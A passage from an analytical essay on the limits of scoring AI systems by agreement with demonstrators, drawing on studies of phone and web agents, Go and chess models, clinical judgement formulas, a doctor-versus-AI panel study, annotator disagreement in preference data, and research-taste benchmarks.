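up to a maximum of 1. When one attempt in eight matches, the other seven receive 69% of the usual punishment, and from three matches upwards they receive all of it.

With this change, the 4B model finished 49 AndroidWorld tasks instead of 45, and its success rate on 154 website tasks rose from 22.2% to 24.4%. Its step accuracy on AndroidControl rose from 59.8% to 62.3% when given only the task, but fell from 87.7% to 86.4% when given step instructions. These results fit the idea that the method helps where there is a choice of actions, but the gains are small.

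The method also does not distinguish steps with many good answers from steps where the model's attempts are mostly wrong, since both can produce a low share of matches. In the second case, the lighter punishment spares real errors. Yang and colleagues describe the method as sensitive to its settings. The settings for their 7B model reduce the punishment only when seven of the eight attempts match, and then by 4%. It would be better to know which alternatives are valid, and some newer tests try to establish this by accepting several actions per step.

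### Step matching in 2026

Step matching remains common, partly because live tests are expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 22 evaluations on Online-Mind2Web, and the ten best cost between $171 and $1,610 each. The cheapest of those ten had the highest success rate at the time, 42.3%.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning* introduced a toolkit that runs more than 30 models on five collections of phone recordings and counts matches in all five. It also offers a compromise called semi-online evaluation. In an ordinary offline test, the agent's history contains the annotator's actions but none of the agent's own reasoning. Semi-online evaluation adds the agent's reasoning from each earlier step where its action matched the recording. Across six models, step accuracy measured this way followed AndroidWorld success more closely than ordinary step accuracy did. An agent still gets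 no credit for a valid alternative, so the improvement must come from the more realistic history.

The same work trained agents by rewarding matches, with the drift penalty set to zero, and scored them by matches on new recordings. They outperformed agents that had only imitated the recordings, especially in apps absent from training. This is good evidence against simple overfitting and suggests that rewarding matches does not always require a penalty. But the comparison did not include finished tasks, where a model that had replaced good alternatives with the annotators' favourites would fall behind.

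Developers also risk choosing the wrong settings if they rely on matches. In the toolkit's tests, several models matched more steps when they acted at once than when they first wrote out their reasoning. One model matched 70% of steps on one collection without reasoning and 57% with it. Before reinforcement learning, a version of Yang and colleagues' 3B model trained without reasoning matched 35.2% of steps on Mind2Web, compared with 32.0% for the version that reasoned. But on AndroidWorld, the version without reasoning finished only 6 tasks, while the other finished 15. Their match rates on AndroidControl, 40.2% and 44.5%, put the two in the correct order, perhaps because its recordings also come from phones.

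One explanation is that reasoning leads a model to consider more ways of doing a task. In the toolkit's tests, reasoning spread a model's attempts over a wider range of actions. This lowered the chance that a single attempt matched, but raised the chance that at least one of eight did. Some of the added actions may be valid alternatives and others may be errors, and someone has to look at the actions to tell which are which.

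Chen and colleagues had annotators mark 52,000 steps as right or wrong for the task at hand, rather than compare each action with a recording, so a valid alternative could count as right. The researchers then trained a model to predict these judgements and used its predictions as the reward for an agent practising on AndroidWorld. The agent's success rate rose from 32.8% to 40.5%, compared with 37.0% for an agent rewarded only for finished tasks. Half of the judged steps came from AndroidWorld, which may have given the method an advantage there. Chen and colleagues did not train an agent on AndroidWorld with matched clicks as the reward, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain came from accepting valid alternatives.

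## Studies that judge the demonstrator as well as the system

Chen and colleagues' annotators judged an agent's actions one by one. This method can show that a mismatch with the demonstrator was harmless, but not how often the demonstrator erred. To measure the demonstrator's errors, someone has to judge both the agent and the demonstrator by the same outside standard, such as the result of a game, a fact learned later, or an expert panel's verdict.

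### Go, where the rules decide who won

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory, and the final count determines the winner. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design for comparison, to predict the moves in games between human amateurs, and tested both networks on professional games.

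The network trained on human games matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, while the self-taught network, AlphaGo Zero, matched it in 49.0%. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained program within 24 hours of starting training. After three days, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A larger version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. The game results therefore place AlphaGo Zero above the professionals, even though it matched their moves only about half the time.

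The two measurements test slightly different things. Silver and colleagues measured agreement using the network's first choice, but the program that won the games also searched ahead before each move. Searching raised the larger network's rating from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

A game result also measures play only over a whole game. It shows that AlphaGo Zero plays better than professionals, but not which of its departures from their moves were improvements. Many were probably no better or worse, since a Go position often has several good moves.

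Agreement with experts can still indicate skill up to a point. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network that matched the expert's move in 55% of positions, about as often as a 6-dan player, a strong amateur. Without searching ahead, it beat GnuGo, a traditional Go program, in 97% of games. AlphaGo Zero's larger network also matched professionals' moves more often than its smaller one did, with the larger network matching 51.3%. The two studies used different positions, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that a 6-dan amateur would get a higher agreement score than AlphaGo Zero, even though AlphaGo Zero would easily beat that amateur.

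### Chess models that are meant to predict people

Some systems are meant only to match the person. A chess tutor, for example, might want a model to predict a pupil's next mistake. That model fails if it keeps the queen in a position where the pupil would lose it.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) built Maia, a chess model that predicts the move a person at a given level will make, rather than the move they should make. They took the neural network design of Leela, a strong chess program that learns by playing itself, and trained it on human games without letting it search ahead. They made nine versions, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, and tested them on about 500,000 positions per band. Each version predicted moves best for players rated near the band it was trained on.

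Ordinary chess programs were worse at predicting people's moves, even when the researchers weakened them. The researchers tested 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading program, that searched to different depths. The stronger versions were generally better at predicting people, including weak players. Limiting a program's search evidently doesn't make it play badly in the way people do. Maia, which had a different training target, agreed with people more than any version of Stockfish tested.

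Later models have improved on Maia. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested Maia and later models on 884,049 positions from online games. Maia matched 51.6% of the players' moves, Maia-2 52.0% and their own Maia-3 57.1%. They also used Maia-3's network design in a version of Leela trained for strong play, which beat Stockfish in computer tournaments. The same design can therefore produce a better imitation of people or a better player, depending on what it learns from.

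A model can predict people's moves better when it has information about what affects their play. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that also receives information about the players' clocks. It matched human moves 1.34 percentage points more often than Maia-3 overall, and 4.92 points more often when players were nearly out of time. Scrambling the clock information removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points. The comparison is partly unfair to Maia-3, because its training data left out hurried moves, but the scrambling test avoids this problem by comparing the new model with itself.

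Even for these models, the share of matched moves is an incomplete measure. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the highest achievable share for amateurs is far below 100%, because the same player may choose different moves in the same position. A model that always chooses the most popular move scores highest, yet it is a poor imitation of players who vary their moves.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts people's moves, and it improves as the model gives higher probability to the moves they actually made. If players choose three moves 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model gets the best possible perplexity by giving the moves those same probabilities. Imitating one particular player is harder still. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) found that further training on individual players' games raised the average share of matched moves by only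 0.5%, and concluded that this share is of limited use for judging style.

### Copies that do better than the original

A system trained only on a person's judgements can be more accurate than that person. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg measured accuracy against each patient's existing diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis.

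For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's own ratings from a weighted sum of the 11 scores. Although the formulas used no information about the diagnoses, for 25 of the 29 psychologists the formula's ratings correlated better with the diagnoses than the psychologist's own ratings did. The average correlation was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

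The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same rating. Goldberg separates the effects with an equation:

psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores predicts the diagnosis, and G measures how closely the psychologist's formula resembles that sum. Their product is the formula's accuracy, about 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Rₛ is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the formula's, which averaged 0.77. Multiplying 0.31 by Rₛ gives a first term of 0.24.

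The second term is what the psychologist gains by departing from the formula, for example by noticing a telling combination of scores. C measures how well those departures match the part of the diagnosis that a weighted sum misses. With C at 0.08, the departures add back less than 0.05, which doesn't make up for what the psychologist loses through inconsistency.

If we scored such a formula by its agreement with its psychologist, the correlation of 0.77 would look like imperfect copying. A perfect copy of the psychologist would score 1 but be less accurate than the formula.

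The difference between 0.31 and 0.28 is small, and the outside standard was itself a judgement by clinicians. Goldberg marks three of the seven patient groups as uncontaminated, presumably because nobody had used the questionnaire when diagnosing them. Of these, the formulas did better in the two smaller groups (77 and 42 patients), but the psychologists did better in the largest (181 patients), by 0.20 to 0.13. The formulas' overall lead therefore depends heavily on patients whose diagnoses may have been influenced by the questionnaire.

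An experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Goldberg describes, avoids this difficulty because the experimenters set the right answers themselves. People learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour. One person's judgements correlated 0.84 with the right answers, and a formula fitted to those judgements reached 0.89, although the true rule was not a simple sum.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes found the same effect in graduate admissions. A formula fitted to an admissions committee's ratings predicted students' later success better than the committee did. He also found that formulas with random weights did about as well as those fitted to the judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from applying any sensible rule consistently, and less from capturing how the expert weighs the evidence.

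Averaging several people's judgements also removes inconsistency. The average rating of Goldberg's 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical formula, and a formula fitted to this average did not improve on it. But neither averaging nor fitting a formula removes an error that everybody shares, such as misreading the same scale.

Neural networks can outperform their demonstrators for a similar reason. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained separate chess models on online games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data included the moves and results but not the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

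The models outperformed their demonstrators only when they nearly always played the move they assigned the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can't beat its best demonstrator if it reproduces the demonstrators' moves in their original proportions, at least when each demonstrator contributes equally to every position, because its expected result is the average of theirs. Always playing the most likely move works like a majority vote. Suppose 60% of weak players find the right move in a position and the other 40% make a variety of blunders. A model that copies these proportions blunders 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most common move never does. If 60% make the same blunder, however, the second model makes it every time.

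For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, switching to its most likely move raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, by Stockfish's estimate. The gain was over 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a few blunders decide many of the games weak players play.

The third model did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its players' choices were less varied, so voting cancelled out fewer individual errors. They found less variety among stronger players, but could measure it only in positions that had occurred more than 100 times, which are mostly openings and endgames. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find moves its demonstrators could not.

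Playing the most popular move also maximises expected agreement, so a developer who used agreement to choose between the two ways of playing would have chosen the stronger one. Agreement is a good guide when most demonstrators are right and their errors differ, even if no single demonstrator is reliable. AlphaGo Zero's case is different because it found good moves that were unpopular.

### Doctors and an AI system before the same panel

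Medical studies rarely have an outcome as clear as a game result, so researchers ask other doctors to judge. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. Patients answered an AI system's questions in a chat. The system then suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a doctor saw the patient by video and made the decisions.

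The system and the doctor agreed in 262 of 461 visits (56.8%). Agreement required the same kind of diagnosis, the same drugs and doses, the same types of test and the same referrals. Experienced physicians then rated both sets of recommendations in all 199 visits where the two disagreed and in 85 where they agreed. When the results are weighted to represent all 461 visits, the panel rated 77.1% of the system's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the doctors'. It rated 2.8% of the system's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' as potentially harmful.

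Below "optimal", the panel could rate a recommendation as reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If we count optimal and reasonable ones as acceptable, the published ratings divide the visits as follows:

| | Doctor acceptable | Doctor not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| System acceptable | 70.9% | 15.2% |
| System not acceptable | 8.3% | 5.4% |

By this measure, the system was acceptable in about 86% of visits, though it agreed with the doctor in 57%. The lower bound calculated from the agreement score is correct but too low to be very useful. Subtracting the doctors' 21% of unacceptable decisions from the 57% agreement guarantees only that the system was acceptable in at least 36% of visits.

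We can also use the table to estimate how the panel judged the disagreements, if we assume that it gave the doctor and the system the same verdict whenever they agreed. In about 35% of the disagreements, only the system's recommendation was acceptable, and in about 19% only the doctor's was. In at least a third, both were. An agreement score would have counted all of these against the system.

The panel's written reasons help explain the differences. Doctors most often lost points for leaving out a useful test or treating without one, for departing from guidelines, or for failing to send a patient to be seen in person. They did better than the system at avoiding needless trips to the emergency department and at handling patients whose story changed between the chat and the video call. When the story changed, the doctor had information that the system lacked.

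There are good reasons to doubt the size of the system's lead. K Health, which developed the system, paid for the study, and its employees took part in the rating. The raters knew which recommendations came from the system because its notes and the doctors' notes had different formats. The paper's academic and hospital researchers were fully independent in interpreting the results, but this would not correct a bias in the ratings. Such a bias could explain the whole lead in optimal ratings only if the raters had marked about three in ten of the system's less-than-optimal recommendations as optimal without being equally generous to the doctors.

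The standard may also have favored the system, because an optimal recommendation had to follow clinical guidelines and the developers had built guideline-based rules into the system. The raters read the transcript instead of watching the video, so a doctor who departed from a guideline for a good reason could lose points if the reason was missing from the transcript. The raters did consider some circumstances, such as a patient's travel plans.

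Zeltzer and colleagues also chose complaints on which the system had already done well, such as coughs and urinary infections, and excluded 133 visits in which it gave no advice because its confidence was too low. The results therefore provide little evidence about harder cases. The doctors could see the system's suggestions if they scrolled down, but nobody recorded whether they did. If they sometimes followed the advice, the agreement score of 56.8% is higher than it would have been for two independent opinions.

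More than half of the disagreements needed a third rater because the first two differed widely. Nobody followed up the patients to find out who was right.

### When the judge is wrong too

A panel's mistakes do more harm when they favour one side. Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%, and the panel misjudges one answer in ten regardless of who gave it. The system's measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the doctor's is 74%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the order is still correct. If both are right in 80% of cases and the panel accepts half of the system's wrong answers but none of the doctor's, the system appears to lead by 90% to 80%. Hiding the source of each answer removes one cause of one-sided errors, but it doesn't help if the panel shares a mistaken belief with one side.

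The outside standards in these studies are not equally reliable. The rules of Go settle who won. Stockfish is far stronger than the chess players it judges, but its estimate of a position can still be wrong. A psychiatric diagnosis or a panel's rating is another human judgement, so the people who make it can be wrong, just as the demonstrator can. They may still be better judges than the demonstrator, because they have more time, work independently and can discuss their differences.

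### Asking the demonstrators what they want

When a choice is a matter of taste, the demonstrator may be the best judge. Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, had people drive in a simulator and later experience automated cars with several driving styles, including their own. People tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. They also preferred the style they thought was their own, but were often wrong about which one that was. A car that copied them closely would have had a high agreement score, but they would have liked it less than a more defensive one.

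This was a simulator study, and people might want something different after months of commuting in such a car. But it distinguishes what people do from what they want a machine to do for them, which can't be done from a driving record.

People may also be unable to demonstrate what they want. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe a person using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The joystick is so hard to control that even the person's best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have shown it any movement will conclude that they wanted to spill the coffee, since many other movements would have spilled less.

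Jonnavittula and Losey instead have the robot compare the demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as noisy versions of the same one. Most of these movements spill even more, so the robot can infer that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. The researchers prove that a robot that overestimates a person's abilities may become certain of the wrong goal, whereas one that underestimates them will at worst learn nothing. This conclusion depends on an assumption about the person's abilities, the kind of outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires.

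Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, aim for behaviour that the demonstrator would accept, whether or not it resembles the demonstration. Satisficing is the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They assume that the demonstrator was content with the demonstration and that we know which features matter, but not how much each matters or what minimum standard the demonstrator would accept.

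For a simulated spacecraft landing on the moon, the features might include distance from the landing pad and rotation speed. If a system lands closer to the pad than the person did and rotates more slowly, the person should accept the landing however they weigh the two features. If it lands closer but rotates faster, the person may still accept the landing, but that isn't guaranteed.

To train a system, Shah and colleagues minimise a measure of how far it is from such a guarantee:

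shortfall = Σ max(0, αₖ × (system's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1)

The sum runs over the features, and αₖ sets the margin required on each. A feature adds to the shortfall unless the system beats the demonstrator on it by at least 1/αₖ. This margin makes the system more likely to do well enough in situations it has not practised. In the experiments, a system trained this way achieved guaranteed acceptability far more often than systems trained with existing imitation methods.

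The same comparison could serve as a scoring rule that would give full credit for a different route to a better landing. But the guarantee fails if the list of features leaves out something the person cares about, such as fuel, or if the person was unhappy with the demonstration. By this rule, a robot that spilled slightly less coffee than the person with the joystick would count as acceptable if it did no worse on the other listed features.

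Some choices have no outside standard. If one person prefers a short answer to a question and another prefers a long one, no later event will show which of them was right, and a panel would only add more preferences. Asking the same person again may not settle it either, because they might choose differently the second time.

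## What repeated labelling shows about disagreement in preference data

Chatbot developers collect preference data by showing an annotator a request and two answers and asking which answer is better. They use the picks to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. A reward model's accuracy is the share of new pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer the annotator picked. Researchers test model judges the same way, so both accuracy figures measure agreement with a demonstrator, in this case the annotator.

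Researchers can measure how often people disagree by asking several people to label the same pair, and how often people change their answers by asking the same person to label it twice.

### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two collections with several labels per pair. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four people compared each pair and either called it a tie or marked one answer as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two answers' scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

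A pair of answers counted as divided if annotators favoured different ones, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Agreement corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

Careless mistakes could produce many divided pairs. If one answer in each pair is plainly better and each of four annotators picks the wrong one 10% of the time, they will split on 34% of pairs. But two such annotators would agree on 82% of pairs, or about 0.64 after correcting for chance, which is far above the measured figures. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2 where each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

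Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several sources, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
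| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. They found that more than 75% of disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person.

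The table is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. The researchers inferred the sources of disagreement from the answers, and when three of them sorted the same 50 pairs from each collection, their chance-corrected agreement was just under 0.6. Answers that differ in length may well divide people over length, but an annotator who picked the longer one may have wanted detail or assumed it was more accurate. Errors in the answers also played a part in up to a quarter of the divided pairs, and some annotators probably missed them.

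### How reward models treat divided pairs

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If three of four annotators prefer A to B, the formula fits their picks best when A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. But developers usually combine the labels by majority vote before training, so a three-to-one split produces the same label as a unanimous vote for A. Training on that label pushes the two scores as far apart as it can.

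Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each collection and tested them on 500 new pairs. One of them predicted helpfulness on the 1-to-5 scale after training on combined labels. These are the average gaps between its scores for the two answers:

| Annotators' view of the pair | Gap between the model's scores |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |
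| Divided | 1.22 |
| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The gap was nearly as large when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed. Training a chatbot with this model would reward it almost as much for pleasing one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's reduced the gap from 1.57 to 0.68 for agreed pairs and from 0.86 to 0.34 for ties, so ties still produced about half the gap of agreed pairs. The researchers report that models trained this way also failed to separate divided pairs from agreed ones.

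A single score per answer can't fully describe disagreement. Two answers may have equal scores because nobody cares which one they get, or because half the users love the first and half love the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, to reflect how much people's opinions of it vary. They then tested how often a model rates a random pair of answers that people disagreed about as more divisive than a random pair they agreed about. The new models did so 16 percentage points more often than standard reward models.

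### Allowing more than one answer

Some disagreement arises because the question allows only one answer. A person who thinks that "yes" and "no" are both reasonable answers to whether a comment is toxic still has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with a design in which people mark every rating they consider reasonable.

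Their model of human ratings has three parts. Each person has a stable set of ratings that they would endorse whenever they did the task carefully. Lapses of attention may change the set they report. If they can give only one rating, they pick one from that set, and how they pick affects the data even if nobody made a mistake.

Suppose 30% of people think "yes" is the only reasonable label for a comment, 30% think only "no" is, and 40% accept both. If those who accept both all answer "no" when forced to choose, 30% of the labels are "yes". If they all answer "yes", 70% are. The majority label changes even though nobody's opinion of the comment has changed.

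Forcing people to choose one label can make a bad model judge look better than a good one. For example, people might consider 10 of 100 comments clearly toxic, 50 clearly harmless and 40 open to either reading, but label those 40 harmless when forced to choose. A judge that labels every comment harmless would then agree with people on 90 comments, despite missing all 10 clearly toxic ones. A judge that gets all the clear cases right but labels the 40 unclear ones toxic would agree on only 60.

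Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The judge selected by the usual agreement scores performed as much as 34% worse than the one selected by their methods, which allow for several reasonable ratings. They also show that the best judge by the usual scores can be among the worst by their methods.

The size of this effect depends on how people resolve unclear cases. Existing datasets contain mostly forced choices, so working out which ratings each person found reasonable requires assumptions about lapses and about how people choose among those ratings. Guerdan and colleagues, for example, assume that people who find the same ratings reasonable for an item choose among them in the same way. Asking people for all the ratings they find reasonable removes the need to guess how they choose, but lapses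 must still be allowed for.

For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 Malaysians from several ethnic and age groups and showed them requests with three answers each. Participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and wrote a short reason. The final data cover 107 requests, each judged by three participants.

On 85 of the 107 requests (79%), at least two answers each won approval from two or more of the three participants. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others. The paper's example is the question of when Malaysia became independent, which can be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

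The 79% figure is weak evidence of consensus, though. Participants approved 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If each participant had approved answers at random at that rate, about 80% of requests would have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had grounds for accepting several answers.

A tie-breaking rule could also explain why answer A seemed to dominate. A was the single winner on 57 requests, B on 36 and C on 14, although B received more approvals than A (220 to 212). With only three participants per request, ties are common. If ties always went to the earlier letter, random approval would produce about 56 wins for A, 31 for B and 19 for C. Chua and colleagues do not specify their rule, but their broader point holds, because keeping one winner per request can make nearly equal support look very unequal.

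The requests were also likely to have several acceptable answers. The researchers based them on topics from Malaysian online discussions in which religion, language or region might affect people's views. They intended one of the three answers to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position. The results therefore don't show how often several answers are acceptable when people ask a chatbot about a recipe or a spreadsheet. Twenty people are too few to represent Malaysia, and the paper does not try to estimate national opinion.

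### When the same person answers twice

When each person labels a comparison only once, a split in the labels could come from stable preferences or from inconsistency. If half of all picks go to answer A and half to answer B, half the population may always want A and the other half always want B, or everyone may be choosing at random. Asking the same people again would distinguish these cases, since people with stable preferences would repeat their picks and people choosing at random would repeat them only half the time.

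Let q be the probability that a particular person picks A. For a choice between two answers,

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × (variance of q across people)

If half the population picks A 90% of the time and the other half picks it 10% of the time, each person repeats their own pick 82% of the time, while two random people agree 50% of the time. The difference of 0.32 is twice the variance across people in q, the probability that a person picks A, which is 0.16 here. If everyone has the same q, the difference is zero, and all the disagreement comes from individuals answering inconsistently. In practice, people may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

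In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured how consistently people answer the same survey questions. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which predicted that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes in the United States. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. On average, they gave the same answer about 81% of the time, and the model's predictions matched about 69% of their answers. The researchers divided the model's agreement with each person by that person's own consistency and reported an average of 0.85.

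This ratio is fairer than the raw 69%, because nobody should expect a model to predict answers that people themselves don't repeat. But a model can agree with a person more often than that person agrees with themselves. Someone who picks their favourite of two answers 80% of the time repeats their own pick only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always picks the favourite matches them 80% of the time, for a ratio of 1.18. If a person picks by tossing a coin, any model has an expected agreement of 50% and a ratio of 1, which looks like a perfect score even though the person has no preference to predict.

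Survey questions about politics or religion also differ from comparisons of two chatbot answers. People have often thought about their politics before, but they see the two answers for the first time, so they may well judge them less consistently. The labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from different people, so they measure only whether people agree with each other, not whether each person is consistent.

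Consistent labels can also be wrong. An annotator who always mistakes length for quality will give the same answer two weeks later.

### Judging research proposals

Preferences between research proposals are harder to interpret than preferences about length, because one proposal may really be better, but nobody will know until someone has done the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

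A language model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well on tests fail in real use. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The four worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs. Everyone could then revise their scores and state how confident they were.

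To see whether the process helped, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Since the two pairs had not talked to each other, the comparison does not count one partner persuading the other as agreement:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
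| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose from 53% to 68% when researchers discussed the comparisons and only the judgements they were strongly confident about were counted, which were 65 of the 353 comparisons. Across all comparisons, discussion didn't raise agreement, and experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. Other researchers agree with these answers an estimated 77% of the time. For many pairs, no researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so this estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

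The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored about 41%. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so most of these results are indistinguishable from chance. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models, which again scored near or below chance. General progress in AI between August and November evidently did not bring the models closer to these researchers' preferences.

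### Poor judgement or different judgement

Errors by the researchers can't explain much of the gap. Suppose one proposal in each pair is really better, and researchers make mistakes independently and equally often. Agreement of 77% then means they are right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score about 87%. A model that scores 60% would be right about 64% of the time. On the unfiltered pairs, where researchers agreed only 53% of the time, the same calculation puts both their accuracy and a perfect judge's score at only about 62%.

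But if the researchers prefer different proposals because they value different things, there is no single right answer and this calculation doesn't apply. A model could then score low because it ranks proposals by coherent standards that this group doesn't share. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and other safety researchers might have chosen differently.

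Some of the models' mistakes clearly come from poor judgement. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points, although the order has nothing to do with quality. Models whose answers depended more on the order also tended to score lower. This test needs no human label, so it can reveal a fault whether or not the researchers were right.

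Other mismatches follow a pattern. According to Baig and colleagues, Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have matched them on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Choosing at random would have produced about nine matches, so Fable 5 was probably applying a standard that conflicted with the researchers'.

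Baig and colleagues found that the models probably focused on how well a proposal answered the question, even though the instructions told both them and the researchers not to. The models' explanations suggest that the question determined their choice in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question raised the models' agreement on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Preferring a proposal that answers the question is reasonable in general, but it was the wrong standard for this task.

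The comparison also favored the researchers, who had discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving the scores that produced the 77%, while the models worked alone. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could spend more effort on reasoning, so a model's score can also depend on how researchers run it.

Models do better when research has a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed AI research problem and lets it design experiments, which a second program runs. The score depends on how much computing power the model needs to match a human expert's result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best expert attempt at each task (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This shows that a model can make good research decisions without anyone first checking whether it shares researchers' preferences. Designing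 experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals, though, so the result doesn't show that the models in *TASTE* were right.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, use a standard closer to agreement. They gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and measured how closely their proposals matched what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell well short on specific approaches. This standard doesn't rely on one person's opinion, but it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026.

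### Noise to average away, or information to keep

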